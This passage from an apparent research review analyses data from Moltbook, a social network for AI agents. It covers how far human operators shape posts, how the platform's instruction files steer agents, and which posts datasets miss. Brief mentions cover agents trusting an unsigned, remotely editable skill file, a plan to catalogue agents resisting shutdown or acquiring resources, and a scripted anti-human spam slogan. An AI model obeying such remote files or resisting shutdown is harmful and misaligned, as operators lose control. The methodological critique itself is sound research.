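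How much of this evidence is needed depends on the claim. Showing that a model will write a threat when asked includes showing the operator's request. If the claim is that the model does so unprompted, readers need to see the instructions and messages it received, which are not public. O'Reilly told Field that authorship was "close to impossible to measure" because text arrives through the API and nobody can see what produced it. An operator could publish the logs, but one with a product to sell could edit them first. It would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the result gave the same model the same inputs and got similar posts.

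## How much of the content comes from human operators?

An operator's logs could show who wrote a particular post, but no researcher has such logs for the whole platform. The best-known estimate comes from *The Moltbook Illusion*, in which Li inferred human influence from the timing of posts. Among accounts with enough posts to assess, Li classed 54.8% as human-influenced and 15.3% as autonomous. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) cited this as an estimate that people may influence a majority of active accounts. But timing is weak evidence of who decided what a post says, so the true share could be far lower or higher.

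### What counts as human involvement

The amount of human input behind a Moltbook post varies widely. At one extreme, someone types the text and sends it to the API, as Wired's reporter did in the first week. Other operators tell an agent what to post about and let the model write the text. Some write a persona in SOUL.md once and then leave the agent alone for weeks. Some people write scripts that post the same few lines thousands of times, with or without a language model.

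An operator can strongly influence what an agent posts by writing its persona, without touching individual posts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang et al., 2026) reports on thirteen agents that ran on Moltbook for a week. Four used the same model but had different personas, set in their SOUL.md files. "Oracle", which was brief because its file told it to speak rarely but with surety, averaged 9 words per message, while "Explainer" averaged 261. Agents with the default persona but different models varied less, averaging between 92 and 216 words. Each setting had only one agent, so some of the variation may be chance.

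### Owners, accounts and the puzzle

The leaked database contained 1.5 million agents and roughly 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents per owner, but that average is a poor guide to how many a typical operator had. The site did not limit registrations, so anyone could create agents in a loop. Without the 500,000 agents that a single bot reportedly created, the average would be about 59.

Counting only accounts that posted gives a much lower average number of accounts per owner. Li's data has 55,932 posting accounts and lists 18,651 X accounts as owners, or about three posting accounts per owner. There could be fewer people than owner accounts, since 31% of the owner accounts had no followers and some were probably spares. In the first ten days, 31% of agents shared a base name with at least two others, which also suggests that some agents were created in batches. These included 167 called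 "coalition_node" plus a number, though some shared names, such as "Gpt", may be coincidences.

Ownership figures don't show who writes the posts. If anything, a person with hundreds of accounts is more likely to run them with a script than to write their posts by hand.

Researchers can't use the reverse CAPTCHA to tell how much of the content comes from human operators either. 10a Labs, which dates the CAPTCHA to early February, reports that people can get past it by hand or with a language model. Even a puzzle that no human could solve wouldn't establish who wrote a post, because an agent can solve the puzzle and then publish exactly what its operator dictated.

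### How the timing method works

Li's method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent whenever they feel like it. For each account, Li calculated the gaps between consecutive posts, ignoring comments and dropping any gaps shorter than one second. Li then calculated the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of these gaps.

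Four gaps of four hours each have a coefficient of variation of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.2. Li treats accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous.

The results changed a lot between the version that Li dated 7 February and the one dated 12 February.

| | 7 February | 12 February |
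|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posting accounts | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Minimum posts per account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classed | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous (0.5 to 1.0) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced (above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to leaving out comments and to the longer period, over which some regular accounts became irregular. The higher minimum probably contributed. An account with three posts has only two gaps, *a* and *b*, and the coefficient is then

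|*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*),

which can't exceed 1. Even if the posts came at completely random times, the coefficient would be below 0.5 half of the time. (The version of the standard deviation for small samples multiplies the result by √2, which lowers this to about 35%.) Some of the "autonomous" accounts in the first version may therefore just have had too few posts.

An account needs at least three posts to have a meaningful coefficient, because the method compares the gaps between posts. Li required at least five, and so could not classify 46,094 accounts, or 82.4% of the total. As shares of all posting accounts, the headline results are 2.7% autonomous and 9.6% human-influenced.

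### What the coefficient gets wrong

One way to test the method is to apply it to imaginary accounts whose authorship is certain.

| Account | Coefficient | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts every four hours without interruption | 0 | Autonomous |
| Same agent, with six posts before and six after a 44-hour gap | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
| Agent posts every four hours for four days, then every 30 minutes for five | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
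| Agent wakes on a fixed timer and posts on one visit in ten | 0.95 | Ambiguous |
| Script publishes its operator's own text every hour | 0 | Autonomous |

The 44-hour gap is the length that Li gives for the platform's outage. The agent in the second row has ten gaps of four hours and one of 44, with a mean of 7.6 hours and a standard deviation of 11.5. More data would barely help. With *n* regular gaps and one outage, the coefficient is

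10√*n* / (*n* + 11).

The coefficient falls below 1.0 only after 77 regular gaps, or almost 13 days of posting, and below 0.5 only after 378, or about nine weeks. Li's data cover 14 days, so an agent that posted every four hours on both sides of the outage could not have counted as autonomous. A shorter outage would raise the coefficient less, but even a 24-hour gap gives the twelve-post agent a coefficient of 1.0.

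Li's methods section lists only one exclusion, gaps under one second, and none of the robustness checks removes the outage. When Li repeated the analysis in windows of about three days, the autonomous share was 9.2% from 30 January to 2 February, which overlaps the outage, 47.9% in the days after the restart, and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. Both later figures are far above the 15.3% for the full two weeks. Short windows can make accounts look more regular than they are, and many accounts in the later windows were new, but the outage probably explains much of the difference.

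The third row of the table reflects the platform's cut in the minimum time between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. Studies give different intervals because of this change. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instruction files and dated it to 5 February, in the middle of the period Li's data covers. An agent that followed the platform's instructions exactly and posted on every visit would look human-influenced as a result.

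Agents that choose whether to post create a further problem. If an agent wakes on a perfect timer and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation of its posting intervals is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three out of four visits. The method is therefore more likely to classify an agent as autonomous if it posts almost automatically than if it often decides to stay silent, although the second kind is arguably more autonomous.

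Agents on timers also run less regularly than scheduled. Wilson and colleagues set their agents to run every 20 minutes, or 504 sessions a week, but each completed about 400 because rate limits and manual restarts disrupted the schedule.

Zerhoudi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that irregular accounts need not be run by humans. They examined the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their collection, counting both posts and comments, and found that 99 were irregular at a cut-off of 0.7. Yet the median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and many were under one minute. One account acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for anyone typing.

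These accounts act in bursts and then pause. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and leaves five comments 20 seconds apart has a coefficient of variation of about 1.9, even though its timer is perfectly regular. Li avoids most of this problem by leaving out comments, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) also argues against Li that irregular timing does not prove human authorship, and describes three agents whose machine-like timing, in Lewis's view, rules out a human puppeteer. Such timing does rule out a person typing each message, but an operator could still have told the agent what to write about.

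The method can also wrongly class accounts as autonomous, as the last row of the table shows. Li concedes that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts. Simple scripts can produce the same pattern. In one group of 156 posts about "CLAW Mint", 64% came from accounts that Li classed as autonomous. Price and colleagues describe such posts as formulaic token commands, so many of these accounts may be scripts that make no decisions.

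### The outage as a test

Li had no accounts of known authorship on which to validate the method, and relies mainly on the outage instead. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that the coefficient therefore detects human involvement.

But the site had reset every access key, so every account needed its operator to install a new one, even if the operator never wrote a post. An early return shows that an operator was paying attention. Attentive operators may also prompt more often, but the test can't separate attention from prompting.

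The outage itself also produces part of this result. An account that posted both before and after the outage has a very long gap in its record, which raises its coefficient. Many accounts in the overall figure posted on only one side of the outage and have no such gap. A population in which every account posted on a perfect timer would therefore pass this test, because the accounts that returned after the outage would look irregular and the rest would look regular. A fairer comparison would remove the outage from every account's record before calculating the coefficients.

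Li appears to have carried over the test from the first version without repeating it. The 36.9% nearly matches the share of human-influenced accounts in that version (36.8%), but the latest version puts the share at 54.8%. Using the newer share would shrink the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, assuming that the 87.7% stayed the same.

The outage dates are also doubtful. Li places the outage between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours, not 44. 10a Labs recorded 511 posts by two spam accounts between 17:48 and 20:53 on 31 January, and Li's own data include comments from 2 February, both when the site was supposedly down. If the restart time is wrong, the accounts that posted in the "first six hours" may not have been the first to return.

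The paper also contradicts its main finding about who came back first. One passage says that agents on a heartbeat needed no manual work and resumed before human operators did.

The results of Li's other checks changed between versions. In February's first version, Li reported that irregular accounts were more likely to belong to X users without followers (28.5% of the most irregular accounts, compared with 18.3% of the most regular) and to post promotional or scripted-looking text. Li called this agreement strong evidence for the method. In the latest version, neither owners nor content was significantly associated with timing, and Li describes that independence as informative because each signal captures something different. Since Li interprets both agreement and independence in the method's favour, these checks give it little support. Li acknowledges finishing the study in under three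 weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Tracing six viral themes

Li also searched for the first post on each of six themes and checked the timing of the account behind it.

| Theme | First account's timing | Fall in share of posts after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
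| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Too few posts | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Too few posts | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

From this, Li concludes that the themes behind the headlines were "overwhelmingly human-driven" and emphasises that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify only four of the six originating accounts. If timing were unrelated to viral themes, four random accounts would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), or 68% of the time at the early window's 9.2% autonomous share.

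The first post to match a keyword also may not be the source of a theme. Li's keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match, on 28 January, was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li took its sophistication as a sign of careful human composition, but language models can easily write such posts.

Li's verdict on hostility to humans depends entirely on how far the theme's share of posts fell after the restart, because Li's rule attributes any theme that fell more than twofold to human operators. Li reasons that such content needed operators to keep it going. But the site was filling up with automated token messages at the time, which would lower every other theme's share even if just as many agents wrote about it. If token messages made up 57.2% of posts after the restart, as they did in Feng and colleagues' data, every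 other theme's share would have fallen 2.3-fold for that reason alone.

The two versions are consistent with this explanation. Li first measured a threefold fall in hostile posts. The latest version adds several days, including 9 February, when nearly all posts were token messages, and reports a sevenfold fall. Since the threefold fall came before most of the token messages, some of the decline is probably real. Operators losing interest could explain it, but so could agents moving on to other subjects.

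### Accounts run by script

The evidence is much stronger for scripts, which leave patterns that neither a person typing nor an ordinary agent would produce. Li found that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those collected in the first ten days. Nearly all of the comments with a usable date came from 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

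That makes a single controller likely but not certain. The four accounts' comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, so Li does not rule out several operators, or one operator using many templates.

The 32.4% is a share of Li's sample, not of the platform. Li's full data contain 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments that the site had counted by 10 February. The four accounts' known comments make up 3.4% of that total.

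10a Labs describes an even faster operation, in which two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute. These make up 3.1% of the 228,684 posts in the data, and most carried the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans". A researcher who counted posts hostile to humans could mistake the output of one person's script for widespread hostility.

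Li's timing method classified the accounts behind a group of these posts as human-influenced. This is reasonable in that a person presumably chose the slogan, but no one typed out all 5,000 copies. The same label also covers an operator who chats with an agent before each post, and the two cases differ greatly in what researchers can learn about the model from the agent's text.

Repetition gives a rough idea of how common scripts are. In the Observatory Archive, Gautam and colleagues found that 14.3% of posts had the same author and title as another post, and 18.5% of comments repeated the text of another comment by the same author. These counts may include agents that repeat themselves without a script, and they would miss scripts that vary their wording.

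### Daily rhythms

People sleep, so a site where people write the posts should be quieter at some hours. Gautam and colleagues found that each hour of the day had between 3.45% and 5.34% of posts, close to the 4.17% that an even spread would give. They take this as a sign of automation and attribute a slight rise in the daytime to the time zones of operators who start their agents by hand.

Price and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Six hours of the day accounted for 54.8% of the posts in their data, and activity peaked between 15:00 and 17:00 UTC, during the working day in Europe and the Americas. The 20 busiest accounts all had an uneven posting rhythm. These patterns could suggest human involvement, but the researchers decline to draw conclusions about who wrote the posts.

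Neither a flat nor a peaked activity curve is reliable evidence of authorship. Operators in different time zones who prompt their agents during the day could together produce a flat curve. Timers could produce a peaked one, since OpenClaw lets operators restrict the heartbeat to certain hours.

Data collection may also have shaped both curves. The Observatory Archive's limit on posts per request may have cut off the busiest hours, which would make activity look more even across the day. In Price and colleagues' sample, 39% of the 20,040 posts came from 2 February, so the apparent daily rhythm may largely reflect that one unusual day. Comparing individual accounts over several weeks would be more informative than pooling all accounts.

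### What range the evidence allows

Some researchers think public data can't show how much of the content comes from human operators. According to Li, the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, analysed about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Li objects that the institute treated the difficulty of attribution as a conclusion. But Price and colleagues also say that public traces cannot establish whether a human, an agent or a script is behind an account. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its findings to text that looks agent-like, because nobody checked that the accounts were non-human.

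Error rates matter here for the same reason they matter in bot detection on human platforms. Suppose that 10% of accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the people. Out of 1,000 accounts, it flags 90 bots and 90 people, so half of the flagged accounts are human. Researchers couldn't work out the true number of bots from the 180 flagged accounts without knowing how often the detector is wrong.

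The same calculation applies to Li's 54.8%. Assume that every account with regular human prompting scores above 1.0, and that a fraction *f* of the other accounts does so too. The true share of human-prompted accounts is then

(0.548 − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

If the method never mistakes an automated account for a human-prompted one, the share of human-prompted accounts is 54.8%. If it makes that mistake for 30% of automated accounts, the share is 35%, and at 50% it is 10%. An error rate of 50% is quite plausible given the outage and the change of interval. The share could also be above 54.8%, because operators can prompt at regular times and some of the ambiguous accounts may be human-prompted.

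The timing evidence is consistent with humans prompting anywhere from a small minority to a large majority of the accounts that Li classified. It provides no estimate for the 82% of accounts that posted too little to classify. A share of accounts also can't be treated as a share of posts, because some accounts post thousands of times as often as others.

The range is narrower for other kinds of involvement. People probably typed only a small share of comments by hand, given how many arrive within seconds, although a person could have typed any particular post. Scripts probably produced at least a seventh of posts, judging by exact repeats, and more than half during the weeks when token messages dominated. Operators' choices of model and persona affect nearly everything their agents write.

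Researchers could narrow the range of estimates for human prompting by testing Li's method on accounts whose authorship is known. Wilson and colleagues' thirteen agents posted in public and ran on a timer, so their coefficients could be used to measure how often the method mistakes such agents for human-prompted ones. Measuring the opposite error would require a matching group of accounts whose operators prompt every post.

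## How do the platform's own instructions and rules shape the posts?

Moltbook's owner writes part of the agents' prompts, because agents fetch the platform's heartbeat.md file on each visit. The owner can influence thousands of agents by editing that file. Reddit also sets rules and ranks posts, but it doesn't give users a checklist to work through each time they open the site.

### How the files reach an agent

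The main file is Moltbook's *SKILL.md*. Version 1.9.0 probably dates from the second week of February, because it limits new accounts but has no rule about cryptocurrency. It contains the commands for posting, commenting and voting, a list of rate limits and some "ideas to try". It also has the lines that agents copy into their own checklists so that they fetch heartbeat.md every 30 minutes. The January installation commands, in the copy that Willison published, did not save a third file, rules.md.

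Agents download heartbeat.md again on each visit, so a change to it can take effect within hours. But the copied lines and the saved skill.md stay the same until the agent or its operator updates them. Since the copied lines set the time between visits, some agents that joined in January may have kept visiting every four hours after the platform switched to 30 minutes.

Security reviewers have criticised this arrangement. *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* points out that skill.md is unsigned and that agents trust whatever it contains. *Moltbook*, a page on the skill registry ClawHub, includes a scan that rated the skill "suspicious", partly because whoever controls the remote files can change what agents do later. This is also a problem for researchers, because the files they read today may differ from the ones an agent read when it wrote a post.

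In an undated log on the agent-building service ChatBotKit, an agent fetched heartbeat.md and skill.md, opened a summary page called /home, found five notifications and replied to comments on its own posts. Later versions of the social platform's files set out the routine in this order.

### Six changes and what followed

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the files' influence using 41 snapshots from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The snapshots run from 30 January to 5 March and include 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md. The researchers compared consecutive versions and found six changes. For each change, they compared activity in the seven days before it with activity in the seven days after it (four days for the last change).

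| Date | Change | Activity before and after | Other events in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect | Database leak and outage |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% | Comment flood that day, token messages from 9 February |
| 8 February | Limits on an account's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 | Token messages |
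| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the submolt "general" | Crypto posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 | Posting peak on 11–12 February |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle, looser advice on following accounts | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 | New checklist within a week |
| About 1 March | New checklist | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 | Surge that began after 25 February |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints changed behaviour immediately, while agents ignored advice until it became a step in the checklist. For example, skill.md had long recommended upvoting, but the checklist didn't include it until March, when a new version told agents to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

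Two of the six changes don't fit this rule. The first was a hard limit with no visible effect. The last came before a 48% fall in posting, which the researchers attribute to the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". That line is advice, since an agent could ignore it.

The evidence that checklist steps work is also weak. Upvotes on comments rose slightly, but the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The new checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. Posts from the last four days had less time to collect votes and replies, which could mask a real effect.

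### How much a before-and-after comparison can show

A before-and-after comparison works best when only one thing changes. These changes were three to eleven days apart, so none of the six comparisons covers two weeks with only one change. The platform was also only a few days old at the first change, and during the study it went through a security breach, an outage, worldwide news coverage and several floods of spam.

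The limits on new accounts seem to have had the largest effect, reducing first-day actions by 88%. But first-day posts barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent. Nearly all of the drop was in comments, which fell from roughly 29 per new agent to fewer than one. A limit of 20 comments can't explain why an agent that would have written five wrote none. Perhaps a few accounts had written almost all of the comments, and the limit stopped only them. The new agents may also have differed from earlier ones. There were 68,629 in the week after the change, compared with 24,478 the week before, and they arrived just as automated token messages took over the site.

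Commenting fell sharply across the whole platform at that time. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded up to 2.2 million comments a day in early February and fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. Established accounts must also have been commenting very little, although the first-day limits did not apply to them. Subtracting the change among established accounts from the change among new ones would give a better estimate of the limits' effect.

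Most of the decline in cryptocurrency posts after the rule was not specific to cryptocurrency. Crypto posts in "general" fell by 83%, but their share of the submolt only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that all other posts there fell by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500. By the week before 25 February, the crypto share had dropped to 15.1%, which could be a delayed effect of the rule or the end of a craze.

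After the platform introduced the puzzle on 25 February, posting rose by 160%, the share of posts flagged as spam almost doubled, and the crypto share of "general" rebounded to 53.1%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the looser advice on following accounts contributed. A simpler explanation would be a surge in posts from software that never attempted the puzzle. Multiplying the daily totals by the share of posts marked "pending" gives about 3,500 pending posts a day before the change and 21,100 after it. That rise accounts for nine tenths of the overall increase. Verified posts rose by only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day.

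This also affects the researchers' conclusion that the puzzle failed to reduce spam. If pending posts were invisible to visitors, the puzzle may have hidden much of the spam that the crawler collected. Calculating the spam rate among verified posts alone would show whether the puzzle reduced spam.

The fall in posting after 1 March is similarly weak evidence, because it began at the peak of this surge. Posting fell to 17,616 posts a day, which was still above the 12,176 from before the puzzle. The date of the checklist change is also uncertain, because the archive first captured the new version on 5 March.

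The files very likely had some effect, since the model reads them just before it acts, but the study doesn't reliably estimate how large the effects were. The platform could measure them by sending one version of heartbeat.md to a random half of its agents and another version to the rest over the same week.

### Themes the platform suggested

The files also suggest topics. In the later version of his study, Li found the phrase "my human" in 17.2% of posts before the outage and 4.4% after it. He attributes the phrase to the platform because skill.md included the prompt "share something you helped your human with today". The file also calls owners "your human" throughout, so an agent that writes "my human" is only changing the pronoun.

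Li thinks the phrase became rarer because the outage temporarily disrupted the platform's suggestions. He doesn't show that this happened, and agents that came back would have fetched the files as before. As with Li's other themes, the flood of token messages could explain much of the fall, since it alone could have lowered the share to about 7.4%. A change in the file may explain some of the rest, because version 1.9.0 no longer contains the prompt that Li quotes.

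Li also searched for posts that match the file's suggestions more closely, and found 5,585, or 2.46% of the total. Of these, 3,110 were about life as an AI, 1,720 asked for advice on a tricky problem, and 755 described helping "my human". This count doesn't measure the file's total influence, because some agents would have written about life as an AI without any suggestion, and others may have picked up the file's vocabulary without matching Li's patterns.

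The matching posts averaged 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for the rest, a 4.9-fold difference (4.2-fold in Li's earlier version). But the rest are a poor comparison group because Li's method classed 52.5% of them as promotional, compared with 16.6% of the matching posts. If promotional posts received no upvotes, the non-promotional posts would average about 46 upvotes in the matching group and 16 in the rest, a 2.8-fold difference. Timing could explain more of the gap if the matching posts came disproportionately from the launch days, when vote counts were higher and probably inflated. Agents may also like posts that follow the suggestions, but these averages don't establish that they do.

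### Limits, filters and moderators

Version 1.9.0 allows one post every 30 minutes, one comment every 20 seconds and 50 comments a day. In their first 24 hours, accounts can post once every two hours, write up to 20 comments and create one submolt, but they can't send private messages. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the first-day limit as three posts, but new agents averaged 3.57, so either the platform didn't enforce that limit or the two-hour rule applied instead.

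The platform's server did not always enforce the limits published in its files. The four accounts behind the comment flood of 5 February averaged almost 30,000 comments each that day, when the published maximum was 100. Another account, ClaudeOpenBot, wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours with a median gap of 2.2 seconds, despite the 20-second rule. The rule from 31 January may therefore have had no visible effect because the platform wasn't enforcing it.

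Posting limits that work can also distort the data. They apply to each account, so anyone who wants to publish more than 48 posts a day has to register more accounts, which inflates the count of "agents".

The January 2026 version of Moltbook's *Terms of Service* let each X account claim only one agent. Most owners seem to have complied, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the X accounts in their data controlled exactly one. Li's average of three posting accounts per listed owner may therefore mostly reflect agents that nobody had claimed or whose owner was missing from the data.

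A later copy of Moltbook's main file, *skill_book.md*, describes stricter filtering. The platform automatically removes posts about cryptocurrency unless the submolt's creator has allowed them. The puzzle applies to comments as well as posts, but administrators and "trusted agents" can skip it, so a study of visible posts will overrepresent trusted accounts and agents whose software completes the puzzle. Among posts with a recorded pass or fail, about 85% passed in the week before 25 February and 83% in the week after. Most of the hidden posts therefore probably came from accounts that never submitted an answer.

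Plenty of cryptocurrency content got through. Gautam and colleagues used word patterns to classify the posts in their archive, which runs to mid-April, and labeled 64.1% of them crypto-related. The patterns are broad and would match any dollar sign followed by two or more capital letters, but cryptocurrency would still be a major subject even if the true share were much lower.

Little is known about how the platform moderates other content. It marked 10.0% of the posts and 1.1% of the comments in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data as spam, but it is unclear how it decides. Li credits a platform intervention with ending the February comment flood, although the people behind the flood may have stopped on their own. Zerhoudi and colleagues used automated labeling to class 688,418 posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and ten accounts wrote a fifth of them. The crawler could still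 collect all of these, so moderation was probably light, but the data can't show how much the platform had already removed.

Agents have few moderating powers. In version 1.9.0, the creator of a submolt can appoint moderators, change its appearance and pin up to three posts. The file has a command for agents to delete their own posts but none for removing other agents' posts. Pinned posts get extra exposure regardless of their votes. The archive by Gautam and colleagues marks these posts, so researchers can exclude them when studying popularity.

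### What changed under Meta

In its January terms, which had five short clauses, Moltbook made agents "responsible for the content they post" and asked owners to monitor them. Within days of its purchase in March, the platform made users, rather than agents, fully responsible for the agents' actions and required users to be at least 13, Digital Today reported, citing Business Insider. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* adds that the new terms require parental consent for minors and warn against relying on what agents write.

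Owners who are liable for their agents may give them more cautious instructions or withdraw them, though nobody seems to have measured either effect. Around 17 March, Meta reportedly cancelled all access keys, so each owner had to accept the new terms and pass a verification step before their agent could return. Any change in the posts after that date could come from the new rules or from the loss of agents whose owners didn't complete these steps.

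The January terms did not mention research or data collection. Crawlers kept working after the sale, and De Marzo and colleagues were still collecting data in October. There is no sign of a formal arrangement for researchers, so their access seems to depend on Meta keeping the interface open. Meta's plans for the site could also lead to different instructions. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company spoke of "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses", a different purpose from casual conversation.

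### When a shared pattern may describe one text file

Several patterns that researchers have found across Moltbook match wording in version 1.9.0 of skill.md.

| Pattern on the site | Matching text in the file |
|---|---|
| 63.4% of posts are in "general" | Every example post uses "general" |
| 36.4% of submolts contain exactly one post | The first idea to try is creating a submolt |
| Many introductions have titles like "Hello Moltbook!" | The example post has that title |
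| Only 0.016% of comments have a downvote | There is a command to upvote a comment but none to downvote one |
| Agents tend to be agreeable | The example comment is "Great insight!" and the example reply is "I agree!" |
| AI and technology is the top topic in 79.7% of submolts with at least ten posts | One idea to try is discussing "AI topics" |
| Agents often write about consciousness and memory | The example searches mention both |

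The link between the platform's instructions and agents' behaviour is most convincing for the "general" submolt. The interface rejects a post that doesn't name a submolt, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that "general" was the only one in the posting examples across all 41 snapshots. Downvotes are another strong case. Someone who didn't know that the instructions lack a downvote command could easily conclude that language models are reluctant to criticise each other.

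Other matches may not result from the instructions. Language models are often agreeable without an example to follow, and the platform may have chosen its example searches because agents were already discussing consciousness.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute behaviour to the instructions if it shifted after they were edited, and to the models if it stayed the same through all six edits, as the agreeable tone did. But persistence doesn't show that the models are the cause, because the behaviour could come from a line that none of the edits touched. By the same reasoning, the concentration of posts in "general" would be a property of the models, yet the researchers trace it to the instruction files. A better test would give the same model the file with and without the line in question.

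Edits can also make results misleading when a study combines data from different periods. In "general", the crypto share was 15.1% in the week before 25 February and 53.1% in the week after. If the submolt's share of all posts stayed the same, a study of the whole fortnight would report about 43%, which matches neither week. Analysing the posts made under each version of the files separately avoids this but leaves only short periods. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the longest stretch without a known change is the eleven days from 14 to 25 February.

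## Which agents and posts are missing from the record?

Moltbook datasets contain only what agents published and a crawler later saved. Agents that never joined, read without replying, or stopped within minutes leave little or no trace. If these agents differ from the ones that kept posting, conclusions drawn from the saved posts will have survivorship bias.

### Agents that never posted

Agents whose operators never connected them to Moltbook have no chance of being sampled, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. For example, operators who worry about security were probably less likely to send an agent to a site that had exposed its database. Moltbook's agents may therefore publish passwords more often than agents in general would.

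Only about 6% of registered accounts have ever posted or commented. Many of the other 2.7 million never had an agent behind them. The security company OX Security probably overstated the problem when it called 99% of an earlier total of 1.6 million accounts fake, because that would leave 16,000 genuine accounts, fewer than the number of human owners Wiz had counted. OX Security also reports that accounts cannot be deleted. If so, the total still includes abandoned accounts.

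### Silent heartbeats

Agents that read a post without replying leave no public trace, so a rare response can look common. Suppose a provocative post gets 1,000 replies, each from a different agent, and 20 of them (2%) are alarming. If 100,000 agents read the post, only 0.02% of them replied in an alarming way. If each of those agents received the post on ten visits, the rate per reading was 0.002%. Researchers can calculate only the first of these rates from public data.

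Without the number of readings, a comparison between models can even come out backwards. In this invented case, two models read equally many posts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts read | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Replies | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Alarming replies | 200 | 100 |
| Alarming share of replies | 2% | 10% |
| Alarming replies per post read | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Model A is twice as likely as model B to write an alarming reply to a post it reads, but model B looks five times as alarming in the public data.

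The same problem affects trends. The March checklist included a rule against posting just because time had passed. Suppose such a rule halved the number of ordinary posts but had no effect on alarming ones. If 100 of 10,000 posts had been alarming before the rule, 100 of 5,050 would be alarming after it. The alarming share would nearly double, from 1% to about 2%, even though no agent had become more inclined to write such posts.

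Votes don't identify the missing agents, because the interface gives the total for each post but not who voted. Moltbook's servers receive a request whenever an agent fetches the feed, so the company could in principle count how many agents received a post, but outside researchers can't.

A list of cases can't show how often agents behave in a certain way when they have the chance. The post *moltbook data repository*, on the forum LessWrong, shares a copy of Moltbook's data and describes a plan to list "in the wild" examples of agents resisting shutdown or trying to acquire resources. Such a list would leave out the occasions when agents could have done these things and didn't.

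### Blocked and deleted posts

A post that the server rejects for breaking a rate limit probably leaves nothing for a crawler to find. Posts waiting for the agent to solve the maths puzzle do leave a record. The corpus that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected labels posts as verified, pending, failed or bypassed, so researchers can compare hidden posts with visible ones.

Posts that the platform removes quickly are easy to miss. A collector that checks for new posts every two minutes would catch only about 5% of those that disappear within six seconds. Brach and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset lacks deleted and heavily moderated content.

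Price and colleagues requested comments for 18,553 posts that should have had at least one, and 1,006 of the requests (5.4%) returned nothing. Either the posts had been deleted or the requests had failed, so at most about 5% of these posts were deleted after the crawler listed them and before it requested their comments. This figure does not include posts that disappeared before the crawler first listed them.

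The corpus by Zerhoudi and colleagues also has a deletion flag, which the crawler added in a second pass. Researchers can use it to check whether deleted posts differ from surviving ones in topic, author or votes. They can also repeat an analysis without the deleted posts to see what a later crawl would have found. The number of flagged posts is only a minimum count of deletions, because posts deleted before the first pass are absent from the corpus and those deleted after the second still look live. The flag alone doesn't show whether the agent or the platform deleted a post.

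Frequent copies of the site could help show when a post disappeared. *moltbook data repository* describes a plan to publish a copy every five minutes. If each copy came from a fresh crawl of the whole site, comparing them would narrow the time of disappearance to within a few minutes.

### How deletion changed Twitter data

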